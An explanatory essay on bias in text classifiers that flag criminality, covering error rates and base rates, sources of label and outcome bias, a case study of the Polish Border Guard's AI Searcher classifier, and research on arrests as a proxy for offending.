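# Bias from training data, categories and outcomes in classifiers that detect criminality from text

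## What a criminality classifier built from text does

A criminality classifier built from text is a program that takes in a web page, a tweet, a police report or a prisoner's message and labels it, or a person connected with it, as criminal, dangerous or likely to offend. Like other classifiers, such as spam filters, it learns from labelled examples to assign each input to one of a fixed set of classes. *NLP for Social Good* (Karamolegkou, Borah and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds classifiers for text, have searched social media posts, police reports, health records and news articles for patterns of violence, perpetrators and victims.

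People want such a tool because it could save time and because they hope it will be neutral. Police officers have wide discretion over whom to suspect, and together their choices fall hardest on poor people and people of colour, so a program that works from data looks like an improvement. *Disparate Impact in Big Data Policing* (2017), a law review article about crime forecasting, calls the promise of neutrality "little more than a useful sales tactic" for now. Anyone who builds a forecasting system has to make design choices that can reproduce the old discrimination or introduce new forms of it, and builders of text classifiers face the same choices.

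### From labelled texts to a score

Suppose a police force wants to find threats in public posts. It collects some posts and hires annotators to label each one "threat" or "no threat", though a model can also do the labelling. The developers then split the labelled posts into groups. In a worked example about loans, *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) splits 1,000 records into 600 for training, 100 for comparing versions of the program during development, and 300, unused until then, for a final test.

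The simplest kind of text classifier stores a number, called a weight, for every word. To score a post, it adds up the weights of the words in it and converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. The weights are arbitrary at first, so the scores are worthless. The training procedure compares each score with the post's label and adjusts the weights slightly to move the score towards 1 for "threat" or 0 for "no threat". It repeats this many times over the 600 posts. "Kill" ends up with a high weight, but so does any other word that happened to be common in the posts labelled as threats, such as the name of a neighbourhood or a slang spelling. Larger models replace the word weights with numerical representations of whole passages, but they too learn by matching scores to labels.

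This procedure does not check the labels. In testimony to the US agency that enforces employment discrimination law, Barocas and Selbst (2015, *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas*) said that the computer "necessarily takes its training examples as ground truth". Leaving out race or age does not keep them away from the program either, because language carries a lot of information about whoever produced it, as Hovy and Prabhumoye (2021) point out in *Five sources of bias in natural language processing*. In their example, "That was a sick performance!" expresses praise when a teenager says it and disgust when an octogenarian does.

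To turn a score such as 0.83 into a decision, somebody has to choose a threshold, say 0.5, above which the program flags a post. A higher threshold means fewer false alarms and more missed threats. People with different stakes will want different thresholds. Suresh and Guttag note that in predictive policing, the police may care most about not missing anyone dangerous, while the communities being watched may care most about wrongful flags.

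### Counting the errors

Here is an invented test on 1,000 posts.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled "threat" | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Labelled "no threat" | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all cases that truly belong to the class the classifier is meant to detect. If the labels are right, it is 50 in 1,000, or 5%. Recall, the share of positively labelled cases that the classifier flags, is 40 of 50, or 80%. The false positive rate, the share of negatively labelled cases that it flags, is 95 of 950, or 10%. Precision, the share of flagged cases that carry the positive label, is 40 of 135, or about 30%.

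About seven in ten flags are false alarms, even though the program catches four in five threats and wrongly flags only one in ten harmless posts, because harmless posts outnumber threats nineteen to one. If the same program runs on 10,000 posts, of which 50 are threats, it still flags 40 threats but also flags 995 harmless posts. Precision drops to about 4%, while recall and the false positive rate stay the same.

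Overall accuracy, the share of all posts that the program gets right, is close to useless here, because a program that never flags anything would score 95%, higher than the 89.5% in the table.

### Text, event and person

A label of "criminal" can attach to three different things, and a lot of confusion comes from sliding between them.

A criminality classifier can label a text, an event or a person. It labels a text when it marks a post as a threat or a page as an offer of forged documents, and the Polish border guard's detector of criminal texts starts from this kind of label. It labels an event when it finds, for example, an assault described in a police report or news story. When it labels a person, that person may be the author or somebody the author describes. The author and the person described are often on opposite sides of a crime. Police officers write reports and victims write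 complaints, and both kinds of text are full of the vocabulary of crime.

The classifier computes how closely a text resembles the examples with the positive label. Concluding from this that a person is a criminal takes several more steps, each of which can fail in a different way. In the earlier example of 135 flagged posts, suppose the annotators went by wording alone, and that of the 40 posts labelled "threat", 12 quote a threat somebody else made and 8 are jokes or song lyrics. In the remaining 20 posts, 15% of those flagged, the author actually threatens someone. Whether those 20 authors broke the law depends on the statute and the circumstances, and whether any of them will hurt anybody is a separate question.

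A classifier can mistake song lyrics for threats. Suresh and Guttag describe research on the Twitter posts of gang-involved young people in Chicago, where phrases that might read as aggression elsewhere came from a local rapper's songs. Experts from the community, hired to interpret the tweets, recognized the lyrics. A classifier that relies on resemblance to its training examples can also miss real threats. Karamolegkou and colleagues observe that threats and abuse are often euphemistic or coded, and a real one may not resemble anything in the training set.

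A classifier that reads every text correctly can still misjudge the people who wrote them. *Fairness and Machine Learning* (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, 2022) describes a "leap of faith" in all statistical decision making, in which an institution finds a pattern that holds across a population and then treats an individual as if they were bound to follow it. If 30% of the people who write in a certain way later offend, a classifier that labels everyone who writes that way a future offender is wrong about 70% of them.

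### What counts as bias

Every classifier makes mistakes, but "bias" here means systematic error that falls more heavily on some groups than on others, whether or not anyone intends it. *Disparate Impact in Big Data Policing* also distinguishes the statistical sense of the word from its everyday sense of prejudice.

Suppose we divide the 950 posts labelled "no threat" in the invented table by their authors' dialect. Speakers of dialect A wrote 750, and the program flags 45 of those posts, or 6%. Speakers of dialect B wrote 200, and the program flags 50, or 25%. The overall false positive rate is still 10%, and anyone who looks only at that figure will miss that the program flags harmless posts in dialect B about four times as often as those in dialect A.

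In *Predictive Biases in Natural Language Processing Models*, Shah, Schwartz and Hovy (2019) define an error disparity as a larger gap between the true value and the prediction for people with one attribute than for people with another. They define an outcome disparity as a departure of a group's predictions from an "ideal distribution" that the designer has to specify. That distribution is hard to specify for crime, since nobody has a full count of who commits offences. They consider a model with either disparity biased for a particular application, though the same model may be unbiased in another.

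A test can show an error disparity only if its labels are correct. If the annotators misread dialect B and labeled harmless posts as "threat", and the classifier learned to do the same, the test would count those mistakes as correct predictions.

A number like "four times as often" also doesn't show why the difference matters. Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020), in *Language (Technology) is Power*, surveyed 146 papers on bias in NLP and found that their motivations were often vague. For example, some papers used "racial bias" to mean bias expressed in a text, while others used it to mean bias against the text's author. The survey asks that an analysis state what kinds of system behaviour are harmful, in what ways, to whom and why. It sorts harms into allocational ones, where a system distributes resources or opportunities unfairly, and representational ones, where a system demeans a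 group or portrays it less favourably than others. Thirty of the papers gave allocational harm as a motivation, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it.

For the invented classifier, a statement that meets the demand might be that speakers of dialect B who have threatened nobody are four times as likely as speakers of dialect A to have a post sent to an officer, and that some of them will face questioning or surveillance because of it. It could also include that the system treats their ordinary way of talking as a sign of crime, which insults them even if no officer acts on a flag.

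### Where the bias enters

Some of the error comes from the training data, through who was sampled or how their texts were labelled. If the police force gathers its posts mainly from one neighbourhood it already watches, the data will have selection bias, which is distortion caused by which texts or people enter the data. If its annotators do not know the local slang and mistake banter for threats, they introduce label bias, which is error in the labels that differs systematically between groups.

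The classes can cause errors even when the sample is good and the annotators are careful. An annotator who can choose only "criminal" or "not criminal" has no accurate label for a woman's account of being beaten by her husband, because the text describes a crime that its author did not commit. If the annotator chooses "criminal", the classifier learns to treat the woman as an offender, and if the annotator chooses "not criminal", it learns that the text does not describe a crime.

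The outcome is what the label stands for. The user wants to predict an intended outcome, such as whether an offence took place, but the data contain a recorded outcome instead, often an arrest. If two people sell the same drug, one on a heavily policed street and the other in a private flat, police may arrest only the first, so the records would show only that person as an offender.

This division goes back to Barocas and Selbst's *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, a law article first posted in 2014 and completed in 2016. Their example was hiring, which they explained in plain language in testimony in 2015. An employer who wants the "best" candidates must first turn that word into something measurable, a step they call defining the problem. The computer then learns from examples, which may reflect the prejudice of earlier managers or come from a skewed sample. *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2016),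 a set of lecture slides, treats choosing the "target variable" and its class labels as a single act of interpretation at the outset. Text about crime gives reason to treat them separately, because replacing arrests with convictions changes the outcome but not the two categories, and adding a third category for victims' accounts does not affect whom the police arrest.

Other authors have cut the process up differently. The table lines up their terms, and the matches are approximate.

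| Problem | Barocas and Selbst | Suresh and Guttag | Shah and colleagues | Hovy and Prabhumoye |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data: who was sampled | Learning by example (skewed sample) | Representation bias | Selection bias | Data |
| Training data: how labelled | Learning by example (tainted labels) | Measurement bias | Label bias | Annotation |
| Classes | Defining the problem | Measurement bias | No separate term | Annotation, research design |
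| Outcome | Defining the problem | Measurement bias | Label bias | Research design |
| Outside these | Granularity, proxies | Historical, aggregation, learning, evaluation and deployment bias | Overamplification, semantic bias | Input representations, models |

A proxy is a feature that correlates with membership in a group, as a postcode does with race. Semantic bias comes from word representations built on other people's text, in which "doctor", for instance, is closer to "he" than to "she". Overamplification can occur even when the data is faultless: Shah and colleagues cite an image collection in which 58% of the captions about a person in a kitchen mention women, while standard models trained on it predicted a woman 63% of the time.

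Distinguishing the sources of bias matters because they need different fixes. Suresh and Guttag imagine a researcher whose program misses heart attacks in women. It improves when she adds more records of women who had heart attacks. Her colleague has a program that rates job applicants and underrates women. He also adds more data on women, but this doesn't help because his labels are ratings from people who underrated women.

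Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, tested something close to this by removing some or all members of the disadvantaged group from the training data, or by switching some of that group's favourable labels to unfavourable ones. They also varied the strength of the proxies, and measured the results on unaltered test sets. Underrepresentation did less harm than the fairness literature usually assumes, but label bias combined with proxies could do far more.

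But their seven datasets were tables and medical images, and text may behave differently. Hovy and Prabhumoye review work which found that programs that learned grammar from decades-old newspapers are markedly less accurate on the language of people under 35 and of speakers of African American English (AAE), a rule-governed variety spoken by many Black Americans. So a gap in the sample probably does more harm with language than it did with those tables. The warning about labels and proxies seems likely to apply to text too, since dialect is a proxy and is present throughout a person's writing.

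## A worked case: the Polish border guard's detector of criminal texts

The Polish State Border Guard protects part of the European Union's eastern border, and some of the smugglers it pursues advertise online. Its officers looked for the adverts by hand. Skórzewski, Pieniowski and Demenko (2022), in *Named Entity Recognition to Detect Criminal Texts on the Web*, report that officers collected and read dozens of web documents in their daily work, most of them irrelevant. Between 2018 and 2021, two universities and a software company built them a search tool called AI Searcher, which cost about 6.6 million zlotys and included a classifier for criminal texts. Nowakowski and Jassem (2021), in *Detection of Criminal Texts for the Polish State Border Guard*, describe how they built and tested the classifier, and they published their data. Their language models are small by today's standards, but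 building such a classifier still takes the same steps.

### From a query to a coloured light

An officer types a query, which one module expands into a set of related queries. Another module translates these into Russian, Ukrainian and Belarusian, and a crawler fetches pages in those languages and in Polish. The translation module then translates the foreign pages into Polish. The classifier marks the texts most likely to be criminal red, suspicious ones yellow and the rest green. Potentially criminal texts go to the top of the list. Officers can overrule the classifier with a click, and the designers planned to retrain it on these corrections.

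This is a fairly modest use of a classifier. An officer reads the text before anyone acts on it, so a wrong red light may waste no more than a minute of reading. A criminal text wrongly given a green light moves down the list but stays on it.

Nowakowski and Jassem argue that criminal texts use much the same vocabulary as legal ones. A licensed shop and someone selling smuggled vodka both write about brands, prices and delivery, so a keyword search would not have told their texts apart. Criminal texts are also rare, so a random sample of web pages would contain hardly any for a classifier to learn from.

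They worked around the rarity in three steps. First, officers typed their own queries into a system that ran on the Bing search engine and marked each resulting snippet, the few lines a search engine shows under a link, as "interesting" or "non-interesting". This produced 3,886 labelled snippets, a list of queries that officers cared about, and a set of labelling rules based on the officers' choices.

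Next, a program expanded the officers' queries, sent them to Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo, and kept ten pages of results for each. Two annotators then labelled each snippet. A snippet counted as interesting if at least one of them marked it so, which finds more relevant texts but makes each label less certain. The corpus had 114,432 snippets, of which 2.23%, or about 2,550, were labelled "interesting". The team used 92,028 for training, 10,570 for comparing versions during development and 11,834 for final testing.

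### What "interesting" stands for

The officers marked the texts they wanted to look at, the researchers turned those choices into rules, and the annotators applied the rules. None of them established that a crime had taken place. A positive label therefore means that at least one of two people thought a border guard would want to see the text. The label records an officer's interest or, for most of the corpus, an annotator's estimate of it.

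Whether a text interests the Border Guard is a separate question from whether it is criminal. An officer might well want to read a forum thread in which drug users compare their experiences, or a legal offer of transport across the border, but has little reason to care about an advert for stolen bank passwords, a crime the Border Guard does not deal with.

Interest may even be the better thing to predict for sorting search results, since the tool exists to show officers what they want to read. But the label takes on a stronger meaning later in the project. The annotators chose "interesting", while the paper's title and the description of the red light call the same texts "criminal". KenBIT's *Research and Development Project for National Defense and Security*, a web page by the software company in the consortium, gives the aim of the whole system as detecting crimes and identifying suspects,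 criminal groups and their connections. Skórzewski and colleagues built a part of the tool that picks out names, nicknames, phone numbers and email addresses, which can identify a text's author. An officer could thus get a phone number from a text with a red light and be unable to tell from the colour that the rating was based on annotators' judgments of what was interesting.

### Eight themes and one answer

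The corpus covers eight themes, in very unequal amounts.

| Theme | Snippets | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 80,107 | 70.0% |
| Sale of organs | 10,301 | 9.0% |
| Cigarettes | 7,244 | 6.3% |
| Documents | 5,175 | 4.5% |
| Weapons and explosives | 5,022 | 4.4% |
| Alcohol | 2,904 | 2.5% |
| Sex crime | 2,509 | 2.2% |
| Human trafficking | 1,170 | 1.0% |

Stolen cars and machinery, which also concern the Border Guard, have no theme of their own. The classifier indicates only whether a text is interesting, not its theme. A text from someone selling a few cartons of untaxed cigarettes would get the same red light as one from a gang trafficking people, so an officer who wanted to see the trafficking cases first could not identify them by colour.

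Nowakowski and Jassem see an advantage in pooling the themes because texts about selling and smuggling drugs have a similar structure to texts about alcohol, cigarettes and documents, so examples of one should help with the others. This is plausible for goods sold through adverts, but less so for human trafficking, where the text may look like an ordinary job offer.

Scores for each theme would settle the question, but the paper gives only overall scores, which can be high even if the classifier fails completely on a small theme. The figures in the table include harmless snippets. If human trafficking had the average share of interesting snippets, the corpus held about 26 interesting snippets on that theme, and the test set, which kept the proportions of the themes, held about three. Missing all three would lower a classifier's recall by one percentage point.

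The "non-interesting" label is just as mixed. It presumably covers news reports and texts from licensed pharmacies, but a trafficked woman's plea for help fits neither label, like the beaten wife's account in the earlier example.

### What the officers' queries could find

The corpus consists of snippets that a search engine returned for queries that officers had typed or that a program had derived from theirs. This suits a tool that will work on the results of similar queries. But the corpus will contain little of what officers never thought to search for. The test set comes from the same searches, so it can't reveal this gap, and recall measured on it covers only texts that the queries had already found.

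Drugs take up 70% of the corpus because the Border Guard asked for a focus on the many drug names in criminal slang. According to Jankowska and Pieniowski's *Domain linguistics resources for discovering criminal activities in Polish texts*, an article about the word lists behind AI Searcher, the contractors and the future users put drugs, alcohol and cigarettes first, sex crimes and human trafficking second, and vehicles and weapons third. They considered how often each crime occurred, but also how easy it was to detect online.

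When the two linguists searched for Polish texts, they found drug adverts even on ordinary small-ads sites. They had most trouble finding texts about sex trafficking, people smuggling and paedophilia. Their word list, which the tool uses to expand queries, ended up with 706 entries for drugs and 72 for human trafficking. This shortage can reinforce itself, because a crime that is hard to find adds few words to the list, and the tool then finds few texts about it. A classifier with so few examples will be bad at recognising that crime, so it stays hard to find.

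Search engines cannot find some sellers at all because they do not cover sites on Tor, a network that hides its users' movements and hosts many illegal markets. Jankowska and Pieniowski copied texts from such sites by hand for their own collection, but the classifier's corpus came from ordinary search results. They also observed that criminal slang changes quickly, since a word stops being useful to a group once outsiders understand it. The classifier learned the slang in use when the team collected the snippets.

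The classifier learned from Polish texts but would also judge machine translations of Russian, Ukrainian and Belarusian pages. Nowakowski (2023), in *Quality Optimization Methods in Neural Machine Translation Systems*, compared AI Searcher's translator with Google Translate using BLEU, a score of up to 100 for how closely a translation matches a human one. AI Searcher's translator scored about five points higher than Google Translate from Ukrainian to Polish, about the same from Russian to Polish and six points lower from Belarusian to Polish. It scored nearly eleven points lower from Polish to Belarusian, a direction it needs for translating officers' queries. It learned from only 72,276 Polish–Belarusian sentence pairs, compared with about 19 million Polish–Russian pairs.

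So Belarusian pages are probably in worse condition than the others when they reach the classifier. That could make harmless Belarusian texts more likely to get a red light, or criminal ones more likely to be missed. Nowakowski and Jassem give no error rates by language, so the direction of any bias is unknown. Comparing languages matters more than any other group comparison here, because the tool is meant for monitoring the border with Belarus and Ukraine.

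### What the scores amount to

The team tried seven models. The baseline was the best of several older methods that learn from the labelled snippets without a pretrained language model. The other six had first learned from large amounts of general text. HerBERT, which was pretrained on Polish, performed best, with a precision of 74.13%, a recall of 68.25% and an accuracy of 98.52%.

The paper gives these percentages but no counts of right and wrong answers, so the counts below are reconstructed from the published figures alone. P is the number of interesting snippets in the test set.

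- HerBERT found 68.25% of them, or 0.6825P, and missed the other 0.3175P.
- Those finds made up 74.13% of its flags, so it flagged 0.6825P ÷ 0.7413 = 0.921P snippets, of which about 0.238P were false alarms.
- Misses and false alarms together come to about 0.556P.
- An accuracy of 98.52% means that 1.48% of the 11,834 answers were wrong, which is about 175.
- P is therefore 175 ÷ 0.556, or about 315.

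That gives 215 snippets found, 100 missed and 75 false alarms. Assuming the same 315 positives reproduces the published precision and recall of the other six models to within 0.01 of a percentage point, so the reconstruction is almost certainly right. The table compares HerBERT with two of the other models and an imaginary program that always answers "not criminal".

| | Flagged | Found, of 315 | False alarms | Accuracy |
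|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never flags anything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 97.34% |
| Baseline | 191 | 129 | 62 | 97.90% |
| PolBERTa | 180 | 147 | 33 | 98.30% |
| HerBERT | 290 | 215 | 75 | 98.52% |

Accuracy is again a poor guide: HerBERT beats the imaginary program by only 1.2 percentage points while finding two thirds of the interesting snippets.

Nowakowski and Jassem chose the best model by F1 rather than accuracy. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only when both are high. HerBERT won with 71.07, against 50.98 for the baseline. F1 weights precision and recall equally, but a border guard, or somebody who sells vodka legally, may care more about one than the other. PolBERTa, another Polish model, had the highest precision of the seven, at 81.66%, and raised less than half as many false alarms as HerBERT, but it found 68 fewer interesting snippets.

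The training weights also push a model towards flagging more snippets. The team gave interesting snippets a weight of 1 and the rest a weight of 0.5, so an error on an interesting snippet counted twice as much as an equally large error on a harmless one. For the traffic light, someone also has to choose two thresholds, one between green and yellow and one between yellow and red. The paper does not give these thresholds, and its scores are for a yes-or-no classification.

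With 315 positives in the test set, HerBERT's recall also depends partly on chance. On another test set of the same size and kind, it could easily have been anywhere from about 63% to 73%. The labels record only interest, so it is unknown how many of the 215 snippets HerBERT found came from someone breaking the law.

### The same classifier where criminal texts are rarer

Precision depends on the base rate, as the earlier example of an invented threat detector showed. In this test set, 315 of 11,834 snippets (2.66%) were positive, compared with 2.23% in the whole corpus. HerBERT wrongly flagged 75 of the 11,519 negative snippets, a false positive rate of 0.65%. If that rate and the recall stay fixed, we can calculate the results for 100,000 texts at other base rates.

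| Positive texts per 100,000 | Found | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,662 (as in the test set) | 1,817 | 634 | 74.1% |
| 2,230 (as in the whole corpus) | 1,522 | 637 | 70.5% |
| 100 | 68 | 650 | 9.5% |
| 10 | 7 | 651 | 1.0% |

Where one text in 1,000 is positive, only about one flag in ten is right.

The fixed rates are an assumption, and the false positive rate might be lower than 0.65% on the open web. The officers' queries bring in many near misses, such as legal shops and news about drug seizures, while a random page about football would probably be easier to reject. To keep a precision of 74% at one positive text in 1,000, the rate would have to fall to about 0.024%, roughly 27 times lower. New slang and bad translations could instead raise it.

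When the classifier is used as intended, on the results of an officer's query, the share of criminal texts may well be close to that in the corpus, though it will be far lower for some queries than for others. The low figures apply if somebody later runs the classifier on a different stream, such as every new post on a large advertising site. The published precision of 74% would then be badly misleading.

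### After 2021

AI Searcher did reach its users. Nowakowski writes that the project had successfully deployed it at Border Guard headquarters by the end of 2021.

It is less clear whether the classifier went with it in the form described above. In August 2021 Nowakowski and Jassem still wrote that they intended to deploy it. In 2022 Skórzewski and colleagues described the tool's query expansion, translation and linguistic analysis, but mentioned no classifier or coloured lights. Their outline is brief, so the omission may mean little.

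Jankowska and Pieniowski say that Border Guard specialists are using AI Searcher to add to its word lists. The tool may still be running, since their article cites web pages they visited as late as March 2026. But a version of the article existed by 2022, and their statement about the specialists could date from then.

The only published reaction from officers concerns the part of the tool that picks out names, goods and places. Skórzewski and colleagues found that adding statistics to their hand-written rules improved the test scores, but the officers preferred the rules alone because the other versions seemed less "coherent" and "predictable" to them.

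None of these publications reports how many red lights officers opened, how many they overruled or how many led to a case. If the system stores officers' clicks as planned, the Border Guard could count the red lights they overruled. To find out how many flagged texts related to an actual offence, someone would have to compare the flags with the case files, which record a different outcome from the one the classifier learned.

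## Choosing the outcome to predict

Anyone who builds a classifier to predict crime has to choose whether to use reports, arrests, charges, convictions or returns to prison as the label for crime. Each of these exists only because someone noticed something and acted on it. The meaning of a high score depends on which one the developer chooses.

### From an offence to a prison record

| Recorded outcome | What has to happen after the offence | How it can mislead |
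|---|---|---|
| Report | A victim, witness or officer notices it, and the police write it down | Many victims stay silent; some complaints are mistaken or false |
| Arrest | The police find a suspect and decide to arrest | Many cases stay unsolved; some suspects are innocent |
| Charge | A prosecutor finds the evidence strong enough and the case worth bringing | Witnesses withdraw; prosecutors drop cases |
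| Conviction | The defendant pleads guilty or a court finds guilt | Some guilty people go free; some innocent people plead guilty |
| Reincarceration | A court or parole authority sends the person to prison again | Offenders who get a fine or probation do not count; people who only broke a condition of release may |

The steps do not always come in this order. Neither party to a drug sale is likely to report it, so drug arrests often happen without an earlier report. A parole authority can send someone back to prison without a new trial. Other recorded outcomes come from a form, such as the box an officer ticks to mark a report as a hate crime.

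Many offences never lead to an arrest, so the label "no arrest" is weak evidence that a person has done nothing. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) cites a US household survey which found that only about two in five violent crimes in 2019 were reported to the police. The paper also analyses violent incidents that police in 16 states recorded between 2007 and 2016. An arrest followed 58% of the murders, half of the assaults, 24% of the rapes and 24% of the robberies. If victims report two in five assaults and half of those lead to an arrest, only one in five of all assaults leads to an arrest.

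A developer might prefer convictions, because a court has tested the evidence and fewer innocent people will get the positive label. But convictions miss even more offences than arrests do. They also reflect any bias in who gets arrested, and prosecutors and courts can add their own. Convictions also take longer, so if the developer collects the data a year after the arrests, people still waiting for trial will have the same label as people who were never arrested.

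### Two groups that offend equally often

Leaving false records aside, the share of a group with a record is a simple product:

recorded rate = offending rate × chance of detection

"Detection" here covers every step up to the recorded outcome. For arrests, the probability of detection is the chance that the police learn of the offence times the chance that they then arrest the offender.

Take two invented groups of 10,000 people who offend at the same rate but live under different amounts of policing.

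| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Offenders (10%) | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Chance of detection | 20% | 40% |
| Offenders with a record | 200 | 400 |
| Offenders without a record | 800 | 600 |
| Recorded rate | 2% | 4% |

Suppose a classifier is trained on texts by these 20,000 people, with the records as labels. If the two groups write about the same things and differ only in a few dialect words, the scores that fit the labels best are 0.02 for a text in A's dialect and 0.04 for one in B's. A text in B's dialect therefore gets twice the score, even though its author is no more likely to have offended.

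With a threshold of 0.03, the program flags everybody in group B and nobody in group A. Of the people it flags, 10% have offended, the same share as among those it does not flag, so it is useless for finding offenders. But it seems to work when measured against the records, because it flags only half the people but 400 of the 600 with a record, a recall of 67%. A test on held-out data would use the same kind of records and give about the same figure.

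If the developer knew the chances of detection, they could correct the recorded rates by dividing by them. Dividing 2% by 0.2 and 4% by 0.4 gives 10% both times. But the chances of detection can't come from the records themselves, and usually nobody has measured them. Groups with equal recorded rates may also offend at different rates. A group that offends at 15% with a detection rate of 20% has a recorded rate of 3%, and so does a group that offends at 7.5% with a detection rate of 40%.

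*Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) cites research in Seattle that used surveys and street observation to estimate who was delivering drugs. Police concentrated on certain areas, and Black people who delivered drugs were more likely to be arrested than White people who did the same. Another study cited in the paper used mobile phone movements to estimate who was speeding, and found that the number of speeding tickets still varied between neighbourhoods after accounting for differences in speeding.

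The choice of outcome also affects arguments about the downsides of making a tool fairer. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, 2026) examines COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants in the United States. Critics of fairness adjustments say the adjustments make such tools less accurate, which leads courts to release more people who go on to offend. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai reply that the critics measure accuracy against rearrest, and that if rearrest is biased, some of the lost accuracy had no value.

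The invented groups illustrate this point. If a lottery that flags half of each group replaced the classifier, recall measured on the records would fall from 67% to 50%, but the lottery would still flag 1,000 of the 2,000 actual offenders, as many as the classifier did. The example is extreme because the groups differ only in detection. With a real tool, some of the lost accuracy might be in predicting offending and some in predicting policing, and the records alone are not enough to separate the two.

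### Whether the record measures what the user means

This is a problem of measurement validity, which is how well a recorded quantity represents the concept it stands for. Validity differs from reliability. Two clerks who count a person's arrests will nearly always agree, so the count is reliable, but it can still be a poor measure of how often that person broke the law.

Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, summarise two studies that developed this idea for machine learning. Jacobs and Wallach explain how a measure can fail to represent its concept, and they ask developers to state the assumptions that connect the two. For arrests, one such assumption would be that people who commit the same offence are equally likely to be arrested, wherever they live. Writing this down lets people who know the local police dispute it.

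Passi and Barocas studied data scientists at work and found that problem formulation, the process of turning a practical goal into a question that data can answer, involved judgment and negotiation. A police chief, for example, might want to find "dangerous people". The analyst can't measure danger, and suggests predicting convictions for violence. There are too few of those to train on, so they agree on arrests for violence, and then on arrests of any kind because the sample is larger. Every step is reasonable, but the program ends up predicting contact with the police, which may still be labelled "danger" on the screen.

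An algorithm can predict a different outcome from the one intended without anyone noticing. An American health programme was meant to find the patients with the greatest medical needs, but its algorithm predicted their medical costs. The cost predictions seemed about equally good for Black and White patients. But at the same score, Black patients were considerably sicker, because less money had been spent on them than on equally sick White patients.

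Developers can sometimes avoid bias from uneven policing by labelling the text instead of its author. A competent reader can tell whether a page offers forged passports without knowing whether the police caught the seller, so the label doesn't depend on where the police patrol.

### When more information makes the prediction worse

Zanger-Tishler and his co-authors show that giving a program more information can worsen its predictions of the intended outcome when the recorded outcome differs from it. Developers often include all the information they have, assuming that anything useless will do no harm.

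They began with a simulation, so they knew each person's true level of offending. Each simulated person lived in an area with more or less policing, and had a level of offending and a level of arrests in each of two periods. Arrests depended on both offending and policing. They then trained a simple model to predict later arrests from earlier arrests alone, and a complex model that also used the area. The complex model was better at predicting later arrests, but the simple model was better at predicting later *offending* when the area had little effect on offending.

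A calculation with invented numbers shows why. Two people were each arrested twice last year. They live in different areas, but in both areas people who offend commit an average of five offences a year. Suppose each person's number of offences next year will be halfway between their number last year and that average.

| | Lightly policed area | Heavily policed area |
|---|---|---|
| Arrests last year | 2 | 2 |
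| Chance of arrest per offence | 20% | 40% |
| Likely offences last year | 10 | 5 |
| Expected offences next year | 7.5 | 5 |
| Expected arrests next year | 1.5 | 2 |

A program that uses only past arrests gives these two people the same score. A program that also uses the area ranks the resident of the heavily policed area higher. That ranking is correct for predicting arrests but wrong for predicting offences, because a person has to offend more to be arrested twice where there are few police.

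The paper also proves that a model will generally predict the intended outcome better without an extra feature if, among people who are alike in every other feature, that feature goes with *more* of the recorded outcome but *less* of the intended one, or the reverse. A developer can check the link with the recorded outcome in the data, but usually has to assume the link with the intended outcome, because nobody recorded that outcome.

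That limitation affects the paper's own test on criminal records. The test used real rearrest data from 25,918 felony cases in a large US county, but the reoffending had to be simulated. Each person's simulated chance of reoffending rose with past arrests, fell slightly with age, and shifted by an adjustable amount if the arrest took place in a heavily policed district. Leaving out the district improved the prediction of reoffending when that shift was negative, but including it was better when the shift was positive enough. A developer can learn from the test how the better choice depends on the assumed shift, but not what the shift actually is in that county.

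Zanger-Tishler and colleagues compared both outcomes using a synthetic copy of the patient data behind the health algorithm described above. They trained two models to predict cost, one with 150 predictors and the other with 128, which left out past costs and demographic details. The smaller model identified more of the patients who turned out to have at least three chronic diseases, whatever the number of places in the programme. It also selected more Black patients.

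However, extra information generally helps if the recorded outcome differs from the intended one only by random noise unrelated to any of the features. Uneven policing would cause this problem, but clerks who mistype one record in a hundred, regardless of whose it is, would not.

Deleting a column, the remedy for bias in a table of data, does not work for text, because a developer can remove street names but not dialect.

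### Arrests for violent crime

Some developers of risk tools accept that drug arrests depend on where officers look, so they predict only arrests for violence. There is a reasonable case for this. In the US household survey, victims of violence describe their attackers, and the racial make-up of those attackers roughly matches that of the people police arrest for violence. Officers also have less discretion over whether to arrest someone for a stabbing than for possessing cannabis. Fogliato and colleagues review work by the criminologists Beck and Blumstein, who concluded that arrests for violence are close to a racially unbiased measure of who commits it. Earlier studies of police records had found that Black offenders were less likely to be arrested than White ones.

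Fogliato and colleagues tested this on about 3.5 million incidents with one victim and one offender, each recorded as Black or White. The table gives the share of incidents that led to an arrest.

| Offence | White offender | Black offender |
|---|---|---|
| Murder | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |

These figures agree with the earlier studies. On this evidence, records of arrests for robbery and assault understate offending by Black people more than offending by White people, which is the opposite of the usual worry.

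Much of the gap comes from geography. In Memphis, 26% of simple assaults led to an arrest, and 89% of the offenders were Black. In and around Nashville, 54% led to an arrest, and 57% of the offenders were Black. Within each city, police arrested Black and White offenders at similar rates. But Memphis accounted for 51% of Tennessee's incidents with a Black offender and only 5% of those with a White one, so its low arrest rate lowers the statewide rate for Black offenders. Detroit has much the same effect in Michigan.

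Fogliato and colleagues offer two explanations, which may both be true. Police may put less effort into investigating less serious violence when the victims are Black, and residents who distrust the police may be less willing to help them. Differences in how police forces record crimes could also play a part.

The formula for the recorded rate can reconcile the survey evidence with the police records. The chance of detection is the chance that a crime is reported times the chance that the report leads to an arrest. Black victims generally report violence more often, and most violence is between people of the same race. For Black offenders, a higher chance of being reported and a lower chance of being arrested after a report may roughly cancel out, which would leave the racial make-up of arrests close to that of offenders.

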